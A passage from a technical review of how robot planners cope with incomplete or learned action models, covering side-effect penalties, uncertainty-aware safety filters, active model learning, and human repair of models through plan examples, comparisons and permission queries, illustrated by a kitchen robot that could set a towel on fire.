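| Goal-preserving | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

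The fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer facts but helped neither animal, because the objective counts every change equally. In one floor-painting problem, a fluent-preserving plan made two changes instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in the other eleven test problems, although ordinary plans blocked goals in only four of those. Goal-preserving plans took 14 to 97 seconds to find, compared with half a second or less for ordinary plans.

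Existing cost-minimizing planners can handle all three objectives. For the fluent-preserving version, Klassen and colleagues add a bookkeeping stage after the goal is reached. A zero-cost step confirms each unchanged fact, and a step with a cost of 1 records each changed fact, so the lowest-cost complete plan has the fewest side effects. For the goal-preserving version, the planner saves the state at the end of the truck's plan and searches from there for a way to achieve each animal's goal. Each goal it can't reach adds to the cost.

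These methods need a model that includes the relevant changes. Suppose the kitchen robot uses a fluent-preserving planner and its goal includes only hot water and a clear counter. The table shows how many side effects different models predict at the end of each plan.

| What the model lacks | No wait | Wait, then move the towel | Move the towel, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 |
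| Effect or variable: fire | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect: burner-hot | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the complete model, the robot waits for the burner to cool before putting the towel on it, even though nobody mentioned fire. If the model omits fire, the planner still prefers that the burner end up cold, but it may put the towel on the hot burner first and wait afterward. If the model doesn't predict a hot burner, waiting has no advantage.

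Policy-preserving and goal-preserving planners also need a list of other agents' plans or goals, and a model of what those agents can do. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals could make a robot disrupt goals that nobody listed. Their methods consider only what another agent can do right after the robot has finished, not a longer series of tasks or agents acting at the same time. Other researchers ask people which changes are harmful and penalize only those changes.

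With a conservative model, the planner can count side effects accurately for every fact in the model's vocabulary. But the model may rule out the least disruptive plan if the traces don't prove that the plan works. If the beaver's actions also come from a conservative model, the planner may wrongly conclude that the beaver could never have reached the tree. The goal-preserving method protects only goals that were achievable before the robot acted, so it would not protect the beaver's access to the tree.

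## Planning under uncertainty about effects

A conservative planner rejects a plan that fails under even one model that fits the traces, so a robot with few traces may find no plan at all. The robot could instead consider actions with uncertain results and penalize plans for that uncertainty. Its action model would then have to include possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones.

### Possible preconditions and effects

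People who write an incomplete model often know where it is incomplete. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives the example of a robot that carries balls between rooms. An engineer suspects that a fault in the gripper keeps it from lifting heavy balls, but can't confirm this before the robot tries. The engineer can list "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball. Actions can also have possible effects. The engineer gives each possible precondition or effect a weight between 0 and 1 to estimate how likely it is to be real, and the default is 1/2.

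Since each possible entry is either real or not, K of them define 2^K complete models, which is more than a million for K = 20. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal:

```
R(plan) = Σ Pr(model), over the models in which the plan reaches the goal
```

Suppose an engineer writes the kitchen model without having seen the kitchen. The kettle may need filling by hand, or a pipe may fill it, so kettle-full is a possible precondition of heat-kettle. The burner may stay hot after use or cool at once, so burner-hot is a possible effect. The model includes the rule that a towel on a hot burner catches fire. If the possible precondition and the possible effect are independent and each has probability 1/2 of being real, each of the four complete models has probability 1/4.

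| Plan | Neither entry is real | Only kettle-full | Only burner-hot | Both | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, towel | Works | Cold water | Fire | Cold water | 1/4 |
| fill, heat, towel | Works | Works | Fire | Fire | 1/2 |
| heat, wait, towel | Works | Cold water | Works | Cold water | 1/2 |
| fill, heat, wait, towel | Works | Works | Works | Works | 1 |

The shortest plan works in only one model, so its robustness is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Each extra step removes one doubt.

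The second and third plans have the same robustness, although the second risks a fire and the third only cold water. Robustness measures how likely a plan is to reach its goal, not how bad its failures are. If the goal didn't mention fire, the second plan would have a robustness of 1. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that an action with an unmet precondition leaves the state unchanged. That is reasonable for a gripper that can't lift a ball, but a stove without a sensor would still heat an empty kettle.

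Uncertainty about an action's preconditions and effects differs from randomness in its outcome. If heating the kettle failed at random half the time, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 7/8. If heating fails because the kettle is empty, all three attempts fail. Nguyen and colleagues therefore represent each possible precondition or effect as a hidden fact that is true or false from the start and never changes. A probabilistic conformant planner then looks for a plan that reaches the goal with at least the required probability.

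A plan's calculated robustness depends on the weights the engineer assigns. In one example, raising the weight of a single possible precondition from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers a plan's robustness from 0.75 to 0.55.

### Averages and worst cases

A robust MDP doesn't need weights. It replaces the single transition model T with a set U of models that might be true, and the planner chooses the policy with the best worst case:

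```
choose π to maximize   min J_T(π)   over all T in U
```

In the kitchen example, a worst-case planner and a planner that maximizes the average can choose different plans. The three-step plan that skips the wait is worth 0.85 under the model without the fire and −29.45 under the model with it, while the four-step plan is worth 0.80 under both. If p is the probability that the model with the fire is correct, the three-step plan is worth 0.85 − 30.3p on average, so a planner that maximizes the average skips the wait if p is below about 1 in 600. A worst-case planner waits however small p is, as long as U includes the model with the fire.

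But a single far-fetched model in U can also determine the choice. If U includes a model in which boiling water always floods the kitchen, the robot may never boil water. The usual calculation makes the plan even more pessimistic, because it picks the worst transition separately for each state and action. The plan could then have to allow for a burner that is stuck off when the robot boils water and stuck on when it moves the towel.

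### What disagreement measures

A neural network has no list of entries for an engineer to mark as doubtful, so researchers usually train an ensemble, a group of networks with the same design and task. Each network starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order, so the networks may learn different solutions.

Disagreement among the members is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as the bounce of a dropped ball, and remains however much data there is. If each member predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state, the variance of their combined prediction has a part for each:

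```
total variance = average of the σ²   +   variance of the μ
                 (aleatoric)             (epistemic)
```

A network that copies the burner's temperature and one that always predicts a hot burner both fit the three kettle traces. For a burner at 20°C, suppose three ensemble members predict 20°C and two predict 200°C. The mean is 92°C and the standard deviation is 88°C, a clear sign that the traces don't determine which prediction is right.

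### Penalties and forced stops

Two methods from 2020 made this kind of warning part of training. Both learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, gives the general form:

```
r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a)
```

Here u(s,a) is the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and the designer chooses λ. In the kitchen example, a model that omits the fire scores the three-step plan only 0.05 points higher than waiting, so any penalty above 0.05 for putting a towel on a hot burner makes the robot wait.

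*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is unknown if the predictions of an ensemble of learned models differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In the rollouts, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and cannot be left. The policy therefore learns to stay where the models' predictions agree.

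*MOPO* includes a proof that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions with low uncertainty. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimate u(s,a) is at least as large as the model's real error. If every ensemble member omits the same effect, their disagreement doesn't satisfy this assumption.

### Uncertainty as a kind of failure

If a planner only penalizes uncertainty, a high enough reward can still lead it to choose an uncertain action. UNISafe, the safety filter introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), prevents this by treating a highly uncertain prediction as a failure, just like a collision. Inside the world model, the filter learns how close each latent state is to an unavoidable failure of either kind, and it intervenes if the next action would bring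 the robot too close.

The filter needs a threshold for "highly uncertain". Seo and colleagues compute the ensemble's disagreement on recordings held back from training and set the threshold so that most of these recordings fall below it. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangers it misses. In a test with a simulated car, the researchers trained the world model on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area. The filter detected 95 percent of unsafe states with the calculated threshold, but only 43 percent when they raised the threshold by 0.3.

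They also found that the filter has to judge the predicted change as well as the predicted state. In one example, the world model simulated a car driving into an area missing from its data, and the simulated car jumped back to a safe place that the data covered. With a detector that checked only whether latent states resembled the data, the filter recognized 56 percent of unsafe states. It recognized 87 percent when the detector also took the action into account.

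In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each method had 1,000 attempts. LatentSafe is a similar filter that ignores uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
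| UNISafe with a simpler measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but replaced more than a third of the actions. The standard version measures disagreement among the ensemble members by comparing their whole predicted distributions, so a difference of 5 degrees counts for less if every member already expects random variation of 20 degrees. A simpler measure, the variance of the members' mean predictions, prevented slightly more failures, but more than a quarter of the attempts ran out of time.

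Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mispredict even a familiar transition. Their filter also starts from labeled examples of known failures, so it depends partly on what people chose to label.

### Caution that follows observed errors

A robot can also detect errors in its model by comparing predictions with what happens. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this comparison to adjust a safety filter as the robot works. At each step, the filter measures the prediction error as the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new observation. It uses recent errors to choose a radius meant to cover 80 percent of errors. The radius tends to grow, up to a fixed maximum, after an error that exceeds it, and to shrink otherwise.

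The filter then searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the least safe one. If that state is too dangerous, a safety policy takes over. This is a worst-case calculation, as in a robust MDP, but recent experience determines the size of the set searched.

One of Cao and Bansal's tests shows how an ensemble can miss an error. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble gave similar uncertainty scores inside and outside the zone, all below its threshold, and the car hit an obstacle. The positions and actions resembled those in the training data, so the ensemble's members all predicted the old speed. Cao and Bansal's filter steered away in time because the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone.

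A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. The researchers replayed 120 recorded attempts, half of them failures, under each of four filters. When someone had jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often stalled.

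Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real robot, there is at least a 75 percent probability that, in a run of T steps, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps. This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction errors, not accidents. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene.

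The method is reactive, as they acknowledge. In the kitchen, an unexpectedly hot burner would widen the radius before the robot reached for the towel, which is a useful warning. Whether the robot then stops depends on safety values learned inside the same world model. If that model never predicted a fire, a towel on a hot burner may not count as dangerous at any radius. If the fire is the first unexpected observation, the filter reacts too late.

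### Where a rollout should end

Uncertainty can also determine how far ahead an agent uses its model. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, a position paper, propose to end a rollout under either of two conditions:

```
uncertainty of the current step   reaches κ₁
sum of uncertainties so far       exceeds κ₂
```

The first rule stops a rollout that enters unfamiliar states, and the second stops one in which small errors have built up. These rules allow long rollouts wherever the ensemble's predictions agree, unlike the safe horizon of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, which depends on the model's worst error anywhere.

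Frauenknecht and colleagues treat the members' predictions as several noisy measurements of one true value, and combine them much as an engineer combines readings from several sensors. For a single number with random variance σ² and disagreement δ², the variance that remains as epistemic uncertainty is:

```
σ²δ² / (σ² + δ²)
```

If the members agree exactly, δ² and the result are both 0, even if the members are wrong. The method therefore assumes that inside the trusted region the members' errors scatter around the truth rather than all falling on the same side of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) relies on the same assumption and describes it as typically true for networks with enough capacity. But capacity doesn't help if the data contain no examples of a burner heating up.

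The results are good when the assumption holds. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world practice and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The robot collected data, a computer used it to retrain the ensemble and improve the policy in simulation, and the robot then tried the new policy.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of ensemble to train a safety filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. They tested it in simulation on walking and on balancing a pole on a cart while moving to a target. Their agent had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the pole task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs.

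The agent started with recorded data and a definition of failure. As it collected more data, the trusted region grew and the filter became less restrictive. Eisele and colleagues point out that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout that region.

### Experiments that settle a doubt

Most of the methods so far avoid uncertainty or wait for it to shrink, but OHCAM, the symbolic learner of Jewett and colleagues, looks for it. For each action and fact, OHCAM begins with simple hypotheses, such as "this action never changes the fact" and "this action always makes it true". It adds conditions only when simpler hypotheses fit the observations poorly. It then chooses the actions for which the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ most.

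OHCAM measures disagreement between hypotheses by entropy. If two hypotheses are equally likely and predict different results, trying the action yields 1 bit of information. If one has a probability of 0.1, the action yields 0.47 bits on average. An informative test may need preparation, such as heating a burner, so OHCAM simulates sequences of several actions under models drawn from its current beliefs. It carries out the first action of the most informative sequence, updates its beliefs and plans again.

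Jewett and colleagues compared OHCAM with Conditional-SAM, the conservative learner for conditional effects. Each learned from 100 actions in six domains and was then tested on ten harder problems per domain. OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from expert demonstrations with 20 percent random actions and was given the maximum number of conditions an effect could have.

| Domain | Problems solved: OHCAM | Problems solved: Conditional-SAM |
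|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

Conditional-SAM did worse in the larger domains because its models were still too restrictive after 100 actions. Part of OHCAM's advantage came from its choice of actions, since other learners also solved more problems when they trained on its data than on random data. The success rate doesn't show how OHCAM failed on the remaining problems. It has no safety guarantee, so some of its failures may have been plans that went wrong during execution.

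To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly corrupted up to 40 percent of the facts in the observations and allowed 250 actions. OHCAM's success rate fell gradually as noise increased, while the other learners' rates fell sharply. On a real robot arm with about 5 percent noise, OHCAM solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks and all five cleaning tasks. A model without conditional effects solved only 20 percent of the block tasks and 40 percent of the cleaning tasks.

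This tolerance of noise comes at a cost. OHCAM multiplies a hypothesis's score by a factor ε for every wrong prediction and by a factor α for every condition. After m fires, the hypothesis "a towel never catches fire" has a score of εᵐ, and "a towel catches fire when the burner is hot" has a score of α. The second wins only if

```
m > log α / log ε
```

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the right side is 3.3, so the robot would have to see four fires before its best model included the rule. With other settings, one fire would be enough, but the learner would also be more likely to mistake a sensor error for an effect.

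### When the experiment is the harm

The most informative experiment may be one that a planner should avoid. In an example from Jewett and colleagues, a robot wiping a plate knocks off a soda can that was standing on it. To learn this effect by experiment, the robot has to knock off a can. OHCAM's score for an experiment has no term for harm, so if the robot considers a towel on a hot burner equally likely to catch fire or not, testing this gets the highest possible score for a yes-or-no question.

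Hansen and Wang used a similar strategy to collect data for a neural world model. Their agent imagined several courses of action and carried out the one for which the model's predictions seemed least reliable. The resulting data helped the model adapt to new tasks with only 50 recorded trajectories, and worked nearly as well as data from human players. The tasks were all simulated, so crashes did no physical damage.

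Eisele and colleagues' filter keeps the agent near what the model already predicts well, so the agent learns slowly about anything farther away. They report that expanding this trusted region efficiently remains difficult when a system has many variables.

A robot often doesn't need to find out whether an action has a suspected harmful effect. Suppose it gives even odds to the hypothesis that towels on hot burners catch fire with probability 0.3. Testing this once has a 15 percent chance of starting a fire, an expected loss of 15 points. If the towel turns out to be safe, the robot saves 0.05 points per job by not waiting, so it would need at least 300 more jobs to make up the loss. With fewer jobs ahead, waiting for the burner to cool is better than testing. However, a planner can make this comparison only if fire is already one of its hypotheses.

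### Agreement on the same omission

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals a gap in the data only if the members fill that gap differently. If all five networks in the kettle example had carried the burner's temperature over unchanged, they would all predict a cold burner, with no disagreement. This may well happen, because many dynamics networks predict the change from one state to the next, which makes "no change" easy for every member to learn.

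*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members yield low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the same problem in networks that process graphs, such as road maps. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed on unfamiliar data where their errors grew, and the ensemble's predictions there scored less than 3 percent better than a single network's.

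An ensemble's disagreement can also understate the error in predictions several steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those in the simulator. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the real error grew.

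Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift back toward situations common in the training data. The members agree about those situations, even though the real robot would not be in them. The world models also predicted more reward than the simulator gave, probably because the familiar situations came from successful behavior. A planner that added up uncertainty along such a rollout could rate the plan as both safe and rewarding. In a comparison model that predicted the robot's physical state directly, an unfamiliar start instead led to unstable predictions and the high disagreement a designer would want. Frauenknecht and colleagues succeeded with models of that kind and left image-based models to future work.

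There is also evidence that warning signals can work for image-based models. Hansen and Wang tested three signals on 9,000 recorded sequences held back from training, and all three tended to rise with the actual error of the rollout. One measures how much a single model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. The sequences came from the same tasks as the training data, so the main difficulty was probably thin coverage. In the slippery zone, the training data covered the place well, but the rule for motion had changed.

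An engineer can use several language models as an ensemble for writing action models. For example, the engineer could ask five of them for an action model of a kitchen and treat any precondition or effect that appears in only some of the drafts as possible, weighted by the share of drafts that include it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that when every model is wrong, such a check reveals the failure only if their answers differ. An effect that all five drafts omit would therefore not be listed as possible.

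### Effects with no probability

All these methods account for uncertainty only among outcomes that a person or program has already represented. Nguyen and colleagues' 2^K models differ only in the K entries that the engineer marked. A worst-case analysis covers only the models in U. OHCAM chooses among conditions and effects built from facts that its designers supply. In the table for the kitchen example, the four-step plan has a robustness of 1 because it works in all four models, but the towel can still catch fire if one wait isn't long enough for the burner to cool.

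In a neural ensemble, if the encoder discards a variable, every member that works from the resulting latent state lacks it too, so an error confined to that variable causes no disagreement among those members.

Reserving a fixed probability for unlisted disasters at every step can make the choice of plan worse. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of an unknown disaster that subtracts 100 points. This lowers a plan's value by about 1 point per step, so the three-step plan falls from 0.85 to about −2.15 and the four-step plan from 0.80 to about −3.20. This widens the lead of the three-step plan, which skips the wait that prevents the fire. The designer would have to reserve more probability for the dangerous step than for the wait, which requires some idea of where the danger lies.

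## Human review of learned models

A person doesn't need to see the robot's data to know that towels burn. People can use such knowledge to correct the action model before anyone uses it, answer questions while the robot plans, or report harm afterward. Reporting harm requires the least knowledge of the model, but some damage may already be done by then.

### Reading the model

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had a language model write PDDL and then explain each action in plain English to people who don't read PDDL. Reviewers described the errors, and the language model turned their comments into changes to the file. People reviewed the actions at the start, so nobody had to inspect every later plan.

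An English translation of an action model includes only the preconditions and effects in the model. If heat-kettle lacks the effect burner-hot, the translation might read "the kettle must be full and the burner free, and afterward the water is hot". Nothing in that sentence is wrong, so a reviewer has to realize unprompted that the burner will be hot too.

The number of possible omissions also grows much faster than the text. In a model with 20 actions and 30 facts, each action could require any fact to be true, require it to be false, make it true or make it false, which gives 20 × 30 × 4 = 2,400 possible lines. A reviewer who reads all of a 150-line file has considered 150 of them. If effects can also depend on one other fact being true or false, another 69,600 lines are possible.

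### Plans that must fail

Reviewers can also correct a model by giving examples of plans. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds. A positive plan works in reality, so it must be valid under the repaired model. A negative plan is valid under the flawed model but fails in reality, and is labelled with the number of the first step that can't be carried out. A program then looks for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that satisfies every example.

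Suppose the kitchen model lacks the precondition kettle-full for heat-kettle, and a reviewer supplies one plan of each kind:

```
must work:             fill-kettle, heat-kettle, wait, put-towel-on-burner
must fail at step 1:   heat-kettle, wait, put-towel-on-burner
```

The positive plan is already valid under the flawed model, so it is not enough by itself to find the error. The negative plan shows that heat-kettle needs something that is missing at the start, when only towel-on-counter is true. The missing precondition could be any of the five false facts, or that the towel is not on the counter. In the positive plan, heat-kettle works when only kettle-full and towel-on-counter are true, which rules out every candidate except kettle-full. The program therefore adds kettle-full as a precondition of heat-kettle.

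Lin and colleagues tested the method on three domains that they had damaged by hand, for example by removing the condition that a robot's gripper must be free before it picks something up.

| Damaged fact | Errors repaired: positive plans only | Errors repaired: both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is on top of the block | 0% | 100% |
| The hand is empty | 30% | 100% |
| The gripper is free | 0% | 100% |

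In the first and third domains, every plan that worked in reality was also valid under the damaged model, so the program found nothing to repair from those plans. In the second domain, the researchers had also removed an effect that some working plans needed. Those plans failed under the damaged model, which exposed part of the damage.

A newer method that learns from a valid example plan also can't restore a missing precondition. According to Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, it can only remove a condition, remove an effect or add an effect.

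Negative plans helped less with random errors. Across 15 standard domains, they raised the average share of errors repaired from 26 to 44 percent. The smallest repair that satisfies the examples is often wrong, and the share of correct repairs stayed about the same, at 70 percent without negative plans and 67 percent with them.

The kitchen fire shows why, although the plan that starts it isn't strictly a negative plan, because the robot can carry out every step. A reviewer could still declare that fill-kettle, heat-kettle, put-towel-on-burner must fail at step 3. If the model lacks the effect burner-hot, a sensible repair adds the effect that heating the kettle heats the burner and the precondition that the burner must be cold before the robot puts the towel there. But another two-line repair satisfies the same examples: waiting empties the kettle, and the robot may move the towel only when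 the kettle is empty. Both repairs add two lines, so a program that only counts changes can't tell which is better.

The program doesn't add new facts to the vocabulary, so the sensible repair is impossible if the vocabulary has no fact for the burner's temperature. It also can't add a new object to an action, so it could not make heat-kettle depend on a gas valve that the action doesn't name.

### Language models that repair the file

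A language model can use the names in the file to tell a sensible repair from an absurd one. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* compares language models with Lin and colleagues' program on 12 domains with random errors. One prompt contained only the damaged domain, and the other also contained the positive and negative plans. The table shows how well the repairs matched the true corrections (F1) and how many example plans behaved as required. The language models used their highest reasoning settings.

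| Repairer | Saw the example plans | F1 | Examples satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program of Lin and colleagues | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

The program satisfied every example but often changed the wrong lines. The language models found more of the right lines but left some faulty plans valid or some working plans invalid. In the Thoughtful domain, GLM, which was not given the examples, and DeepSeek, which was, each satisfied only 6 percent of them. A single wrong line in a frequently used action can probably cause that many failures.

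The examples clearly helped DeepSeek but lowered GLM's F1. Long plans can fill or exceed a language model's context window, and some of the models returned no usable answer for this reason. The domains are also public, so the language models may have remembered the originals from training. An obvious next step is to let a language model rank the possible repairs while a program ensures that the chosen ones satisfy every example. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* leaves this to future work.

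No human reviewer took part in either study. Software computed the example plans by comparing the damaged domain with the correct domain, which a real reviewer doesn't have. A reviewer could instead run a planner on the draft domain and turn each plan that looks wrong into a negative example. Solver feedback alone would not produce such examples.

### Questions about permitted changes

A robot can ask about its plans instead of waiting for a reviewer to find a problem. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Slower routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box. The robot knows that it may change some features of the house, such as its own position, and must not change others. It does not change a feature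 it is unsure about unless the user allows it.

Asking about every uncertain feature would soon annoy the user, so the robot considers a feature only if its best plan would change that feature under some combination of answers. In the example, the carpet, one door and two boxes meet this test, but another door and a third box do not.

If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot picks the set of questions Q with the smallest maximum regret:

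```
regret(Q) = max [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ]   over all Q′ and C
```

Here C is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change, and Q′ is any other set of questions the same size as Q. The term u(Q, C) is the value of the best plan available after the user answers the questions in Q. That plan may change only the features the robot already knew were free and those in both Q and C.

Suppose the robot can ask only one question. The route that needs no permission takes 10 minutes, the route through the door takes 6, and the route over the carpet takes 4. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed opening the door, so the robot takes 4 minutes longer than necessary. If it asks about the door, the worst-case delay is 6 minutes, which happens when the user forbids opening the door but would have allowed crossing the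 carpet. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet to minimize the worst-case delay.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the set of questions with the smallest maximum regret. On 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets, a faster heuristic was nearly as good when few carpets mattered, but noticeably worse when all ten mattered and the robot could ask about four. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by the same researchers, addresses the case in which the robot has no permitted plan. Its method asks about as few changes as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

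These methods assume that the robot's model is complete. The robot asks about the carpet because its model predicts that walking on the carpet will dirty it. If that effect were missing, the robot would cross the carpet without asking. Similarly, a kitchen robot whose model omits fire would not ask before doing something that could start one.

The robot's questions may not reveal a harm even when the model includes the relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues suggest an extension for features that the robot is allowed to change as long as it restores them by the end, such as a door it has to close again. A user might say that the burner is one of these features, since it has to be cold when the robot finishes. The robot could still put the towel on the hot burner and then wait for the burner to cool.

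### Choosing between plans

A user can also compare complete plans. Klassen and colleagues discuss a planner from 2012 that generates a varied set of plans and lets the user pick one. Its purpose was to handle preferences that the user hadn't stated, but letting the user choose can also prevent harm that the model can't represent. A user who knows about hot burners and sees the kitchen plans with and without the wait can pick the safer one, even if the model has no fact for fire.

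However, the planner has to offer both plans. If it measures variety by which facts differ at the end, and the model lacks burner-hot, waiting changes none of those facts, so the planner may show only the shorter plan. Klassen and colleagues also point out that choosing a plan can take more effort than people can give. Choosing also doesn't change the model, so the user may face the same choice again for the next task.

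### Repairing a neural model with comparisons

Reviewers can't correct a neural world model line by line, but they can compare its predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues developed RENEW, a method that retrains a world model on such comparisons. Reviewers choose which of two predicted events is more realistic, not which is better for the task. A reviewer judging task success might prefer a prediction in which a robot reaches its goal by passing through a wall, and training on that choice would reinforce the error.

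RENEW starts with an ensemble of trained models and repeats these steps:

1. Measure how much the ensemble's members disagree about each possible starting state.
2. Choose starting states at random, favoring those with more disagreement, and choose random actions.
3. Generate several possible outcomes for each action and ask which is the most realistic.
4. Pair the preferred outcome with each of the others and retrain the models on these pairs.

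For a single step, the model's own probabilities determine how likely it considers each answer:

```
P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))
```

Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to stopping in front of it. Between these two outcomes, the correct one, stopping, has a probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When the reviewer chooses stopping, training adjusts the network to shift probability from passing through the wall to stopping.

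Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the repairs on models of small mazes. Each model had learned from 500 recorded steps and then received 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the share of single-step predictions that were correct.

| Maze | Before repair | Starting states chosen evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
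| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW performed best in every maze, but its lead over choosing starting states evenly shrank from about 7 points in the smallest maze to under 2 in the largest. The number of labels stayed the same while the number of possible steps grew, so a larger model would probably need more labels for the same improvement.

Evenly chosen questions can make a model worse. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 labels from such questions raised the average prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that questions about states the model already predicts well can overwrite correct knowledge.

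Comparisons carry much less information than real observations. To train a model from scratch, the researchers needed about a million labels to match the accuracy that ordinary training achieved with 1,000 recorded steps. Comparisons are therefore more practical for repairing an existing model than for training a new one.

A program supplied all these labels by comparing each prediction with the true next state. Human labels would contain mistakes, and the worlds were much simpler than a kitchen. The maze results also measure prediction accuracy, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model.

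A reviewer can choose only among the outcomes shown. If the model assigns almost no probability to fire, every option will show an intact towel, and the model won't learn about fire from any answer unless someone adds the true outcome. RENEW may not even query the reviewer about the towel, because it relies on disagreement among the models in its ensemble, and all of them may have omitted the fire.

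### Learning a penalty from feedback

Feedback can also teach a robot to avoid a harmful action without teaching it what the action does. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) keep the robot's original model for its task and add a separate penalty for side effects. The robot collects feedback, trains a predictor that extends the penalties to similar situations, and then plans again. The researchers tested four kinds of human feedback in simulation.

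| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Scores randomly chosen actions | People can seldom give exact scores |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | The robot can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| Correction | Watches, stops the robot and names a better action | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstration | Performs the task a few times | The robot learns nothing about situations not shown |

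In one simulation, a robot pushing a box across a room could dirty a rug. In another, a car driving fast through puddles could splash pedestrians. Corrections needed the fewest samples to reduce the harm. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects even mild harm, also worked well after 500 questions. Demonstrations didn't always prevent the harm, even when the robot received more of them.

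Asking for approval lets a person reject a dangerous action before it causes harm. For example, a robot can ask whether it may put a towel on a hot burner, and the person can say no. But because the robot asks about actions at random, it may ask many questions before it reaches the dangerous one.

The robot then plans with a fixed limit, called the slack, on how much worse it may do its task in order to reduce side effects. The smallest slack that avoids them completely is the difference in value between the best plan with every action available and the best plan without the harmful ones. Suppose the kitchen model includes the burner's temperature but not the fire, and its best plan is worth 0.85. Once a reviewer has ruled out putting the towel on a hot burner, the best plan is worth 0.80, so the necessary slack is 0.05.

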